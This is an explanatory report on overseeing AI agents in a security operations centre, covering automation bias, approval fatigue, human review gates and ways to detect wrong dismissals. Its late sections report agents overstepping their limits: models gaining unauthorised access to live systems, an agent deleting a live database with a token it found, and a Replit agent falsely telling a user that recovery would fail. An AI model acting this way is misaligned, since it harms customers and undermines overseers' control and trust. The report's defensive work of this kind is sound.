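Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts read only the rest. Working this way, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times as many if the agent were less accurate and more of the emails were malicious. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent classified as harmless, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

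### Should people check what the agent calls harmless?

Bono argues that they need not, because analysts will mostly agree with the agent anyway. We can test this claim with the trial's own figures. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, about the same share as in Bono's collection. The agent flags 96 of the malicious emails and 24 harmless ones, and dismisses the other 24 malicious ones. This is roughly the accuracy Microsoft measured on large samples. The table applies the analysts' rates from the trial to four ways of working.

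| What people review | Emails read | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only emails the agent flagged | 120 | 84 | 36 | 13 |
| All emails, with the verdict shown | 1,000 | 97 | 23 | 133 |
| All emails, with "not malicious" verdicts hidden | 1,000 | 104 | 16 | 313 |
| All emails, without an agent | 1,000 | 99 | 21 | 311 |

Closing the dismissed emails unread saves 88% of the reading and avoids most false alarms, but it misses more attacks than any of the alternatives. Even analysts who see the agent's verdict catch 13 of its 24 wrong dismissals, though they have to read 880 emails to do it, or about 68 for each attack they catch.

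Hiding the verdict raises the number of attacks caught from 13 to 20. It also produces about 300 false alarms among the dismissed emails, because the control group wrongly suspected 35% of harmless emails. For ordinary phishing, the work of resolving these false alarms could easily outweigh the harm the seven extra attacks would do. The balance may well be different for alerts about administrator accounts.

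Bono reports that the share of attacks caught did not fall significantly when analysts skipped the dismissed emails, even with the less accurate agent. But those analysts caught 70% on average, compared with 79% for the control group, and the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. Some loss is likely, because when an agent dismisses 20% of attacks, reviewers never see them. The agent had a perfect score on the real emails, but only 11 of them were malicious, so the score is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 24%.

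The estimate for hidden verdicts is probably optimistic. A fifth of the emails in the control group's queue were malicious, compared with fewer than 3% of the dismissed emails in this example. Reviewers who almost never find a malicious email may stop looking carefully.

### How common automation bias is

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites evidence of automation bias in fields from aviation to medical diagnosis. The bias is stronger or weaker depending on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In one cited experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort.

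Some research suggests that professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing their own kind of work, and all four studies without evidence of bias were of this type. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

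Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task for performance-based pay, and the bias was still large. But they were under time pressure, and no real company would suffer if they were wrong, so a SOC should measure the bias among its own staff rather than assume that training has removed it.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The trial lasted 25 emails per person. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when analysts used an agent in their daily work. Two doctoral students joined a large university's SOC for 14 months and built an agent called the Companion, which gathers evidence and drafts the report that closes a case. All its tools are read-only. In the last four months, they offered it to other experienced analysts, and six of them used it on the 108 cases in the study.

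The analysts reused text from the draft in 98 cases (91%), but kept the Companion's verdict in only 72 (67%). In 34 cases, they deleted the action it recommended and closed the case without one. So if a supplier advertises how often analysts use its agent's reports, that figure doesn't measure how often they agree with the agent.

The Companion and the analyst disagreed outright in seven cases, and each time the Companion considered the activity malicious while the analyst closed the case as benign. Only one was a clear error by the Companion, which took an example of password-stealing malware linked in the alert's background notes and reported it as if it had been on the computer. The other six were judgement calls, including four about hostile-looking traffic that the firewall had already blocked.

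The analysts often knew something that the Companion could not look up. Of the 40 alerts the Companion was uncertain about, the analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Using such a service is normal for students but might be alarming at a bank.

Banstola and colleagues see these corrections as some reassurance that analysts do not trust the Companion blindly. But analysts corrected only verdicts of malicious or uncertain. The Companion called 38 alerts benign, and the study's counts imply that analysts closed all 38 as benign. Those verdicts may all have been right, but automation bias would produce the same result, and nobody independently reinvestigated the cases.

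Evidence that analysts could check at a glance persuaded them to use the Companion. At first, the Companion reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three of the study's cases in more than four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, such as a reputation service's entry for an address. Ordinary code takes the screenshots, so the model cannot invent them. The share of the SOC's cases that went through the Companion rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. Other changes, including a better report layout, contributed to the increase.

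Text remained harder to check. In one report, the Companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The Companion had made up the domain, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them 30–50% of their time. One said "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which suggests that a voluntary aid can quickly become a habit.

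### Practitioners' fears and a more favourable trial

Many practitioners worry about that habit. Thurner and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC, and over-reliance ranked highest in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. The causes interviewees named included inexperience, time pressure and exhaustion. A few admitted that they don't always check a model's output. These are opinions, but Bono's trial supports the concern about missed attacks, because seeing the verdict made analysts miss more of them.

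In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, although some interviewees thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their time on reported phishing. If so, a SOC should choose reviewers who regularly handle the type of alert being reviewed, whatever their seniority.

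The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, found more favourable results in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). It randomly assigned 148 participants to work on two simulated alerts with or without an agent from the company Dropzone AI. It reports that analysts who used the agent were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster.

In Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of the agent's users reached the right conclusion about the first alert, compared with 68% of those working without it. For the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. Thoroughness also declined less among the agent's users, who covered 16% fewer of the expected steps on the second alert than on the first, compared with 29% fewer for the others.

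Dropzone AI had a stake in the result. It is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, although the Alliance says the company did not influence the content. Dropzone AI (2025) calls the study both independent and a partnership with the Alliance.

The result may be right but is weak evidence about wrong dismissals. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the study as covering escalated alerts, for which people "validate a malicious finding". An agent can make analysts more accurate on average but also more likely to miss attacks. In Bono's trial, seeing the verdict raised the share of harmless emails that analysts judged correctly from 65% to 86%, but nearly tripled the share of planted attacks they missed.

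Virtualization Review also reports that both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. The analysts without the agent were wrong about a third of the time, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the review was correct.

### How approval becomes routine clicking

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 approval requests in an eight-hour shift, four of which are wrong. Without breaks or other work, the reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each request. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all would take almost 17 hours. The reviewer starts each day by carefully checking the first dozen, and usually finds no errors. After five days, 980 of the 1,000 requests have been right, and checking has begun to seem pointless. The reviewer starts approving requests because they have the usual format.

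Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this effect. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the reviewer in the example did as badly, they would catch only one of the 12 wrong requests they receive every three shifts.

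Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative to these requests, and the testers were not working on their own projects. SOC staff would probably do better. But in real use, people also approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic thinks many people approve them without reading.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper argues that habit explains this better than well-founded trust in the agents, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

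An attacker can exploit this by triggering a long run of harmless requests before the harmful one. The SOC has to send the reviewer fewer requests, because asking for more concentration won't help much. Suppose 150 of the 200 requests are for unusual searches, 30 are to isolate laptops, and 20 concern servers and accounts. The agent can do the searches and isolate the laptops without approval, within the limits of its permissions. Reviewing the remaining 20 would take 100 minutes at five minutes each.

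A lighter load does not guarantee careful review, since even the testers who had seen few requests approved most of the dangerous commands. The SOC can check how carefully reviewers work by planting errors. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on AI. For example, the SOC could insert one wrong request per shift, set the gate to block it even if the reviewer approves it, and tell the reviewer the correct answer right afterwards. If reviewers approve half of the planted errors, the company should assume they approve about half of the real ones.

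### Which decisions need approval beforehand

Requiring human approval is worth the reviewer's attention when an error would do serious damage or be hard to undo, and the reviewer can realistically spot it in time. The table applies this test to the invented company's agent.

| Decision | Human review | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss an ordinary alert | None beforehand | The alert closes |
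| Dismiss an alert about a protected machine or a suspicious sign-in | An analyst judges it with the agent's verdict hidden | The alert stays open and moves up the queue |
| Isolate a laptop | None beforehand | The agent isolates it |
| Reconnect a laptop | An analyst approves | The laptop stays isolated |
| Disable an account or block an address | An analyst approves | The request goes to the next person on call |
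| Isolate a server | The person on call approves | The request goes to a second person, then follows the owner's rule for that server |
| Change a detection rule or a firewall, DNS or sign-in policy | Two people agree, and a person makes the change | Nothing changes |

### What the approver must see

A request for approval should describe what the agent's action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, people had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command whose effect the user could not judge. For instance, a short command that appears to install a program can run anything hidden in the installation script.

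For a request to isolate the payment server, the approver needs:

- the server's name and purpose, taken from the company's inventory, and who will lose service
- the original log records, with links to the systems that hold them
- searches that failed or returned nothing
- the most plausible innocent explanation, such as scheduled maintenance
- how to reverse the action, and how long that takes
- how soon someone has to answer, and what happens otherwise.

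Ordinary code should fill in as much of this as possible, so that the approver is not relying on the model's account of its own decision. The agent's explanation can go at the bottom, marked as the agent's opinion, because an attacker may have shaped it, as Pandey and Bhujang's results for summaries show. Even an honest explanation can do harm. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI, and other research in which explanations reduced that reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. The screenshots at the university SOC made checking easy in this way.

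Rejecting a request should take no more effort than approving it. If "approve" is one click and "reject" opens a form with six fields, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that even a small difference in effort matters.

Grouping related steps into one plan may also help reviewers catch errors. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but 3% of its individual requests. Plans may need more changes, so the difference doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. Still, an approver can judge "isolate this server and disable the two accounts that signed in to it" better than three separate requests that arrive an hour apart.

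### When to judge before seeing the verdict

Hiding the agent's verdict from reviewers makes most sense for dismissals, where Bono found the strongest bias. It matters less for containment requests, because the request itself reveals the verdict.

The analyst receives the alert and its evidence, records a verdict with a one-line reason, and only then sees the agent's verdict. If the two verdicts match, the case closes. If they differ, the case stays open and a second analyst compares the reasons, because the first might just adopt the agent's verdict.

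If the review queue contains only alerts the agent dismissed, the analyst knows the agent's verdict even when the screen hides it. The queue should therefore also contain alerts the agent escalated, and the screen should leave out the agent's confidence level and severity rating. The agent's choice of evidence can also mislead the analyst. If the agent searched the wrong hour and found nothing, an analyst who sees only that empty result may make the same mistake. Fixed searches should collect the basic evidence, and the analyst should be able to run others.

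No SOC can have analysts review every alert without seeing the agent's verdict. The invented company could manage it for suspicious sign-ins, where its agent dismisses about 135 alerts a day. If analysts wrongly suspected 35% of the harmless ones, as Bono's control group did with emails, a second analyst would have to settle about 47 disagreements a day. A SOC that cannot handle that many should hide verdicts only on alerts involving administrator accounts and protected machines.

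Judging cases unaided also keeps analysts in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of AI being introduced. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees feared that a SOC could train a generation of analysts who cannot work without the model.

### When two people must agree

Requiring two approvals is worthwhile for lasting changes that nobody is likely to notice, such as an exception to a detection rule or a looser sign-in policy. One SOC already releases a playbook only after at least two people have approved it, an analyst there told Thurner and colleagues.

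The benefit depends on the two people deciding separately, so the second person should not see the first one's answer. Suppose each would accept a wrong proposal 46% of the time, as Bono's analysts did with false "not malicious" verdicts. If their errors are independent, both would accept it 21% of the time. If the second person just follows the first, both would accept it 46% of the time. At the control group's rate of 17%, two independent reviewers would both be wrong 3% of the time.

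Two reviewers who see the same misleading evidence will often make the same mistake, so it helps if they know different things. For a DNS change, one could be a security analyst and the other an engineer who runs the DNS service and knows whether anyone had planned a change.

Requiring two approvals is a poor fit for urgent containment. Either approver might be asleep, which would delay the response, and the SOC can usually reverse an isolation within minutes.

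### What happens if nobody answers

Every request for human review needs a time limit and a default action, or the outcome is left to chance when nobody answers. If the request is for a lasting change, the default should be not to make it. Silence should never count as consent to loosen a defence, because an attacker could then send the request at 3 a.m. and wait for the time limit to pass.

Containment is harder because doing nothing can also cause harm. When an agent asks to isolate a server, the system might call the person on call, try a second person after five minutes, and after ten apply a default that the server's owner set in advance. The earlier calculation favoured isolating the payment server at 3 a.m. even on fairly weak evidence, so its owner might let the agent isolate it if nobody answers in ten minutes. The owner of a server that keeps a factory running might leave it connected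 and have the system keep calling people.

If an unanswered review request leads to isolation by default, an attacker could exploit this by faking an attack at night. An unanswered request should therefore lead to isolation only if the evidence includes records that an outsider cannot write.

### Is human review too slow to matter?

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that companies will soon run thousands of agents and that human approval isn't always advisable. The breakout times CrowdStrike reports make this a serious objection to human review, because the fastest intruders will spread before anyone can approve a response.

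But human review doesn't delay the decisions in the table that most need speed, because the agent isolates laptops on its own. The changes that need two people are rarely urgent. For example, fixing a detection rule that raises false alarms can wait until morning. For dismissals, a late review is much better than none. If an analyst reverses a wrong dismissal after two hours, a spy who would have stayed for months loses nearly all of that time. A ransomware crew could do more in those two hours, but in the Sophos cases attackers usually took longer than that to go after Active Directory, and far longer to take data out.

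Isolating a server is the case where waiting for approval can do too much harm. Kohgadai's survey showed that much of the delay comes from waiting for someone to look. The review itself can be fairly quick. With the Companion's help, the university's three main users typically closed a case in 8 to 21 minutes, including interruptions. A SOC can remove much of the wait by sending approval requests to a pager instead of the ordinary queue.

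A stronger objection to human review is that software catches errors better than people do. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. For routine actions, a company should prefer such a check to a reviewer with 200 requests. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, and nobody had disguised them to get past the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A reviewer may also know something about those changes that isn't in any log, such as an engineer's plan to replace the payment server that night.

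## Finding wrong decisions in operation and undoing them

Analysts at the invented company review a few types of dismissal before they take effect, but the agent still closes about 2,500 alerts a day that nobody looks at. Some of those closures will be wrong, so the company needs a way to find the wrong ones while the logs still exist, and a plan for repairing the damage.

### Why nobody notices a wrong dismissal

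When an agent wrongly dismisses an alert, nobody reports the mistake, because it doesn't interrupt anyone's work. In *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats*, Lagonsin (2026) quotes an executive at the security company Secure.com who calls a false negative a "silent" alert.

Wrong actions can go unnoticed too. TechTarget reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One of the incidents went undetected for months.

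To find an error later, an investigator needs to know what the agent did at the time. For each decision, the company should record:

- the alert and the exact text the model received
- every search, with its time range and log source, and whether it found records, found nothing or failed
- copies of the evidence behind the verdict, since links stop working when logs expire
- the verdict, confidence and explanation, including any earlier versions
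- the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and any past cases the agent received
- every action the agent attempted, whether the gate allowed it, and who approved it.

The exact text the model received matters because it may not include the evidence of an attack. Canale gave the model 25 events per alert, and some alerts had more. In 6 of 65 attack-related alerts, none of the 25 events belonged to the attack. An investigator who looked only at the full alert would blame the model for a fault in how the system chose the events.

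Elastic's investigating agent lists its searches in its report, so an analyst can repeat them. But the model writes that list and could leave something out. It is safer for ordinary code to write the record, as in the AIDA system that Tsegai and colleagues designed, and to store it where neither the agent nor an intruder can change it. AIDA's record also keeps each proposed verdict and each objection, which helps an investigator find the step that went wrong. Elastic's summary can replace an earlier one when a new alert changes the verdict, so a company that copies Elastic's design should save the old versions elsewhere.

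The records should be kept for at least as long as a patient intruder might stay. BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average, so 14 months is a reasonable minimum. At 100 kilobytes each, 3,000 records a day would take up about 110 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The records will contain text written by attackers, which could mislead any agent that searches them.

### What random checks can find

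The simplest way to look for wrong dismissals is to have analysts reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed alerts. Suppose analysts at the invented company check 100 a day. At a miss rate of 5%, about 0.3 of the 2,695 daily dismissals are wrong, so the analysts find 100 × 0.3 / 2,695 = 0.011 missed attacks a day, or one every 90 days. At a miss rate of 40%, they find one every 11 days.

The sample covers 3.7% of dismissals, so at either miss rate the company finds only about one missed attack in 27. At $15 per check, finding one costs about $135,000 at the lower miss rate. These figures assume the analysts recognise every attack they check. If they see the agent's verdict and accept 46% of its wrong verdicts, as the analysts in Bono's study did, the time to find one missed attack rises from 90 days to 166.

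Random checks are more useful as a warning that the agent has become much worse. If the miss rate rises to 40%, the company has a 93% chance of finding at least one missed attack within a month. But finding none in a month is poor evidence that the agent is good, and doesn't show whether an intruder got in.

### Checking the riskiest closures

The company can find more errors with the same effort by choosing which closed alerts to check. In the earlier example, half of the agent's misses were among the 135 suspicious sign-in alerts it dismissed each day. Checking 100 of these a day would find a missed attack every nine days. The company's analysts already judge these alerts before they close, so later checks should look for other warning signs.

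An empty search is one sign that a dismissal may be wrong. Across the five methods in ALERT-BENCH, 18% of dismissals were wrong when the agent had retrieved nothing, compared with about 9% of the other dismissals. Checking dismissals that followed an empty search would therefore find about twice as many errors per check as checking the others. Other signs include failed searches, investigations that ended early, evidence containing text from outsiders, and several dismissals about the same machine. Lagonsin relays a recommendation from Secure.com to review low-severity alerts that were closed automatically, since one minor event may be part of a larger attack.

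Perhaps 30 of the 100 checks should stay random, because the company may be wrong about which closures are risky. It should report the random and risky samples separately, since the risky sample will have a higher error rate than the agent's work as a whole.

### Planting harmless attacks

Planted attacks give a much faster answer because the company knows the correct verdict in advance. A tester harmlessly imitates an attack technique on a company machine, then checks whether the agent escalates the resulting alert. Two tests a day produce 60 results a month. An agent with a 5% miss rate would dismiss about three of the 60 alerts, while one with a 40% miss rate would dismiss about 24.

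Unlike a replay of past cases, a live test also covers the systems and people around the agent. It can reveal that logs from a source have stopped arriving, that a detection rule no longer works, or that an escalated alert went to somebody who has left the company.

The tests should use ordinary machines at varied times and not appear on any schedule the agent can read. One person on each shift needs a list of the tests so that the SOC doesn't mistake a tester for an intruder. That person must still check that no real intruder is active on the same machine.

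Planted attacks can make the agent miss real ones if it learns from past cases. If analysts close each planted attack as "harmless, authorised test", the agent may start to treat the technique itself as usually harmless, and dismiss the alert when a real intruder uses it. The company should therefore remove the tests from the case history the agent receives.

### Hunting and looking back

Sampling and planted attacks both start with alerts, but in threat hunting, analysts start with a guess about what an intruder might be doing and search for evidence of it. For example, an analyst who suspects that someone is using a stolen administrator account might list every device from which administrators signed in for the first time that month. If the search finds an intruder, the analyst should check whether the agent dismissed any related alerts, because the same error may affect other cases.

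Hunting can also find intruders who never triggered an alert. It works best against spies who stay for months, because a ransomware crew would often finish before the next weekly hunt.

New information about attackers is another reason to recheck dismissed alerts. When a security firm publishes the addresses and files an intruder used, a script can search every dismissed alert for them within minutes if the decision records store these details in separate fields.

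There may be little time to retrieve logs before they expire. Security firms exposed the 3CX attack a week after SentinelOne's detections began to rise, so a customer whose firewall kept logs for seven days would have been losing the earliest records just as it learned it needed them. Copies saved in the decision records would have survived.

### How an agent repeats and learns its mistakes

An agent tends to repeat a mistake on every similar alert, because the same model follows the same instructions each time. Among human analysts, the same person or a colleague may judge the next alert correctly. If an agent mistakes an intruder's remote-control program for the help desk's, it may dismiss alerts about that program on every machine in the company. But once someone discovers the mistake, they can search the decision records to find all the affected alerts.

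An agent that learns from closed cases can also learn mistakes from them. Elastic's published feedback loop shows how this could happen. Before each verdict, an agent called Pattern Finder receives up to 30 days of closed cases from the same detection rule, with instructions to treat the analyst's verdict and summary as the truth. If the agents called a case suspicious and the analyst closed it as a false positive, the analyst's notes can explain why. In Elastic's example, Pattern Finder noticed that the agents had been rating a type of case too severely.

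This protects only against errors that analysts notice. Suppose the agents call an intruder's command harmless, and a busy analyst clicks the "AI Correct" button, which fills in the closure notes and closes the case. For the next 30 days, the agents have a record that a person judged the command harmless, so they are more likely to dismiss it again. Each new closure adds another record, so the mistake still influences the agents after the first record expires. The agreement rate, which Elastic uses to measure correctness, stays high.

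Analysts are an imperfect standard. Ndichu and colleagues list inconsistent preferences among analysts as an open problem for systems that learn from analysts' choices.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar cycle, called error reproduction, in agents that write rules for themselves. A faulty rule leads to faulty actions. The agent later draws a new rule from its record of those actions, and the new rule repeats the fault and remains even if the first rule is deleted.

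Wang and colleagues tested an alternative agent that keeps records of what happened, writes fresh guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterward. Across three models and three sets of simulated tasks, none involving security, it succeeded 5 to 19 percentage points more often than an agent that stored its own rules. It also had a better way of choosing how to use its records, which may explain part of the gain.

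Elastic's design has some of the same protection, because Pattern Finder works out its patterns from scratch for each alert. But the past cases it reads include the agents' own summaries, so it can repeat an error from an old summary.

Errors in an agent's memory can quickly do harm. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), researchers added errors to the starting memory of a driving agent, and its performance fell sharply within 500 runs. A security agent that handles 3,000 alerts a day makes 500 decisions in four hours. According to the same study, some wrong records will get into memory even when people inspect the agent's work.

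A company with a feedback loop can reduce the risk by giving the agent only closures that an analyst reached independently, without the agent's summaries. One-click closures can still count as work done, but the agent shouldn't treat them as evidence. A history of false alarms should never be enough to dismiss an alert, since an attacker can create that history by triggering the same rule harmlessly for a few weeks. When someone finds a wrong closure, they should correct every later closure that relied on it. Elastic's agents make this easier because their instructions require a link to any past case with exactly the same activity.

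### Releasing changes in stages

A new model or a reworded instruction can introduce an error into every decision. Before releasing such a change, the company should repeat the replay test and the manipulation tests. Tests can still miss an error if they rest on the same wrong assumption as the change, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024.

CrowdStrike's EDR software receives frequent updates that describe new attack behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of update could specify 21 values to check, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. For months this did no harm because every update accepted any 21st value, so the software never tried to read it. All 12 automated test cases also accepted any 21st value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update that required a specific 21st value. The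 software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

A separate checking program was also designed for 21 values, so it approved the update. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the company relied on the earlier testing, the checking program and a run of successful releases. An agent with a good record can fail in the same way when it meets something its tests never included.

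The faulty update contained behavioural rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the software's AI detection, so this was not an AI error. It was not an attack either, but criminals took advantage of it. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, and warns of phishing and of websites that impersonated CrowdStrike. Criminals also distributed a malicious ZIP file that seemed to target CrowdStrike's customers in Latin America. People who urgently need a fix are easier to fool with a false one, so a company with an outage should quickly tell its staff where the real instructions will come from.

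CrowdStrike had not released updates of this type in stages. It now sends them to a small group first, watches for crashes and false alarms, and then moves on to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected devices first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

IT teams are still under pressure to hurry. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that they are scrambling to fix flaws that AI has uncovered, and that some of the patches have caused system failures.

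A staged release works less well for an agent's dismissals, because a wrong dismissal doesn't crash anything. If the invented company gave a new version 5% of its alerts, that version would receive an attack-related alert about once every three days. It could miss half of these for weeks before anyone noticed. A better first stage is to run the new version silently on all alerts alongside the old one and have analysts examine the cases where the two disagree. If they disagreed on 2% of alerts, analysts would have 60 cases a day to examine. The comparison won't reveal attacks that both versions miss, so the planted attacks should continue too.

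### Suspending authority automatically

Ordinary code can detect some reasons to demote an agent, such as a changed model or a missing log source, and suspend the agent's authority without waiting for a person. It can do the same when the agent repeatedly fails on planted attacks.

The company has to choose how many planted attacks the agent can miss before it is suspended. Suppose the code suspends the agent when it misses at least 4 of the last 20. In any one set of 20, the code would suspend an agent with a 5% miss rate 1.6% of the time, and an agent with a 40% miss rate 98% of the time. At two tests a day, 20 tests take ten days. Smaller declines are harder to detect. The code would suspend an agent with a 15% miss rate, which is too high under the earlier calculation, only about a third of the time.

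An attacker could try to trigger the suspension, for example by flooding the agent with alerts just before an attack. The code should therefore suspend only the type of decision in doubt and immediately page the person on call. Alerts stay open while dismissals are suspended, and isolation requests go to the person on call while isolation is suspended.

### What to do when someone finds a misfire

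The first wrong decision that someone finds is probably not the only one. The SOC should take these steps:

1. Suspend the agent's authority over the affected type of decision.
2. Save the decision records, and stop the deletion of any logs that are about to expire.
3. Find the cause, then find every decision with the same cause.
4. Reopen those decisions, starting with the ones that could do the most harm.
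5. Search for an intruder on every machine and account involved, and contain any intruder immediately.
6. Reverse the wrong changes, and correct the case history the agent learns from.
7. Fix the cause, repeat the tests, and restore the agent's authority in stages.

These steps can overlap. If the first reopened alert shows an active intruder, the SOC should start containment without waiting to find the other errors. The agent shouldn't recheck its own decisions until someone has fixed the cause of the mistake, because it would probably repeat it. The SOC should reverse some changes sooner than others. It can restore a silenced detection rule at once, but it should examine a laptop before reconnecting it.

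In this invented example, an engineer at the company updates the software that collects VPN logs, and the update renames the field for user names. The agent's searches still use the old name, so they return nothing and report no error.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:00 p.m. | The engineer installs the update |
| Wednesday, 2:14 a.m. | An intruder with a stolen password runs a command on an accountant's laptop; the agent finds no VPN sign-in and dismisses the alert |
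| Thursday, 9:00 a.m. | The agent dismisses a planted attack, and a script alerts the SOC manager |
| 9:15 a.m. | The manager suspends dismissals that rely on VPN logs, and an engineer stops the deletion of old logs |
| 9:40 a.m. | An analyst repeats the agent's search, notices the renamed field and finds the cause |
| 9:50 a.m. | A search of about 4,900 decision records since Tuesday finds 240 dismissals with an empty VPN search |
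| 10:10 a.m. | A script repeats all 240 searches with the new field name; 12 show sign-ins from unfamiliar places |
| 10:40 a.m. | Analysts reach the accountant's case, isolate the laptop, disable the account and end its sessions |
| 5:00 p.m. | Analysts have closed the other 11 cases as harmless and found that the intruder also reached a file server, which the person on call isolated |
| Friday | Engineers correct the agent's searches, and the agent passes a replay of the 240 cases |
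| Monday | The agent resumes these dismissals with a four-hour veto period |
| A week later | The agent dismisses these alerts alone again |

The intruder had more than 32 hours, which is long enough to do serious harm, though attackers in the Sophos cases typically took longer to steal data. If the company had relied on 100 random checks a day, it would have had less than a 4% chance of picking the accountant's alert.

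The analysts avoided most of the work because the decision records showed which searches had returned nothing. Without that information, they would have had to reopen all 4,900 dismissals. Suspending only the affected decisions left people with about 130 extra alerts a day instead of nearly 2,700. The company could prevent a repeat by running an hourly script that searches each log source for a record known to be there.

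### Recovering from real accidents

The best-documented accidents involve coding agents rather than security agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a story closer to a SOC's work, in which an agent rewrote the security policy a company had given it. But the story comes from CrowdStrike's chief executive, and the article does not name the company.

Amazon disputes what caused a better-known incident. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon blames a person's mistake in setting access permissions, not AI, and says the event affected only a cost-reporting service in one region. Both accounts could be partly right, because an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. Amazon has since required a second person to review access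 to live systems.

The cloud company Railway has published a fuller account of an April 2026 accident. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a customer's agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the customer's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and the agent used it to delete the live database with one command.

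Railway's website would have held the deletion for 48 hours so that the customer could undo it, but the agent used an older interface that deleted the data immediately and made the customer's backups appear to be gone. The customer started to rebuild its records from payments, calendars and emails, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway then recovered the data from separate disaster backups, which took about an hour according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface and delayed the deletion of backups.

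When the customer asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". That may be true, but the token's permissions and the command itself are much better evidence of what went wrong than an explanation written after the event.

An agent can also be wrong about whether its mistake can be undone. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that restoring an earlier version would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive then announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SOC staff should practise restoring their systems beforehand, so that they don't depend on the agent's advice after it has made a mistake.
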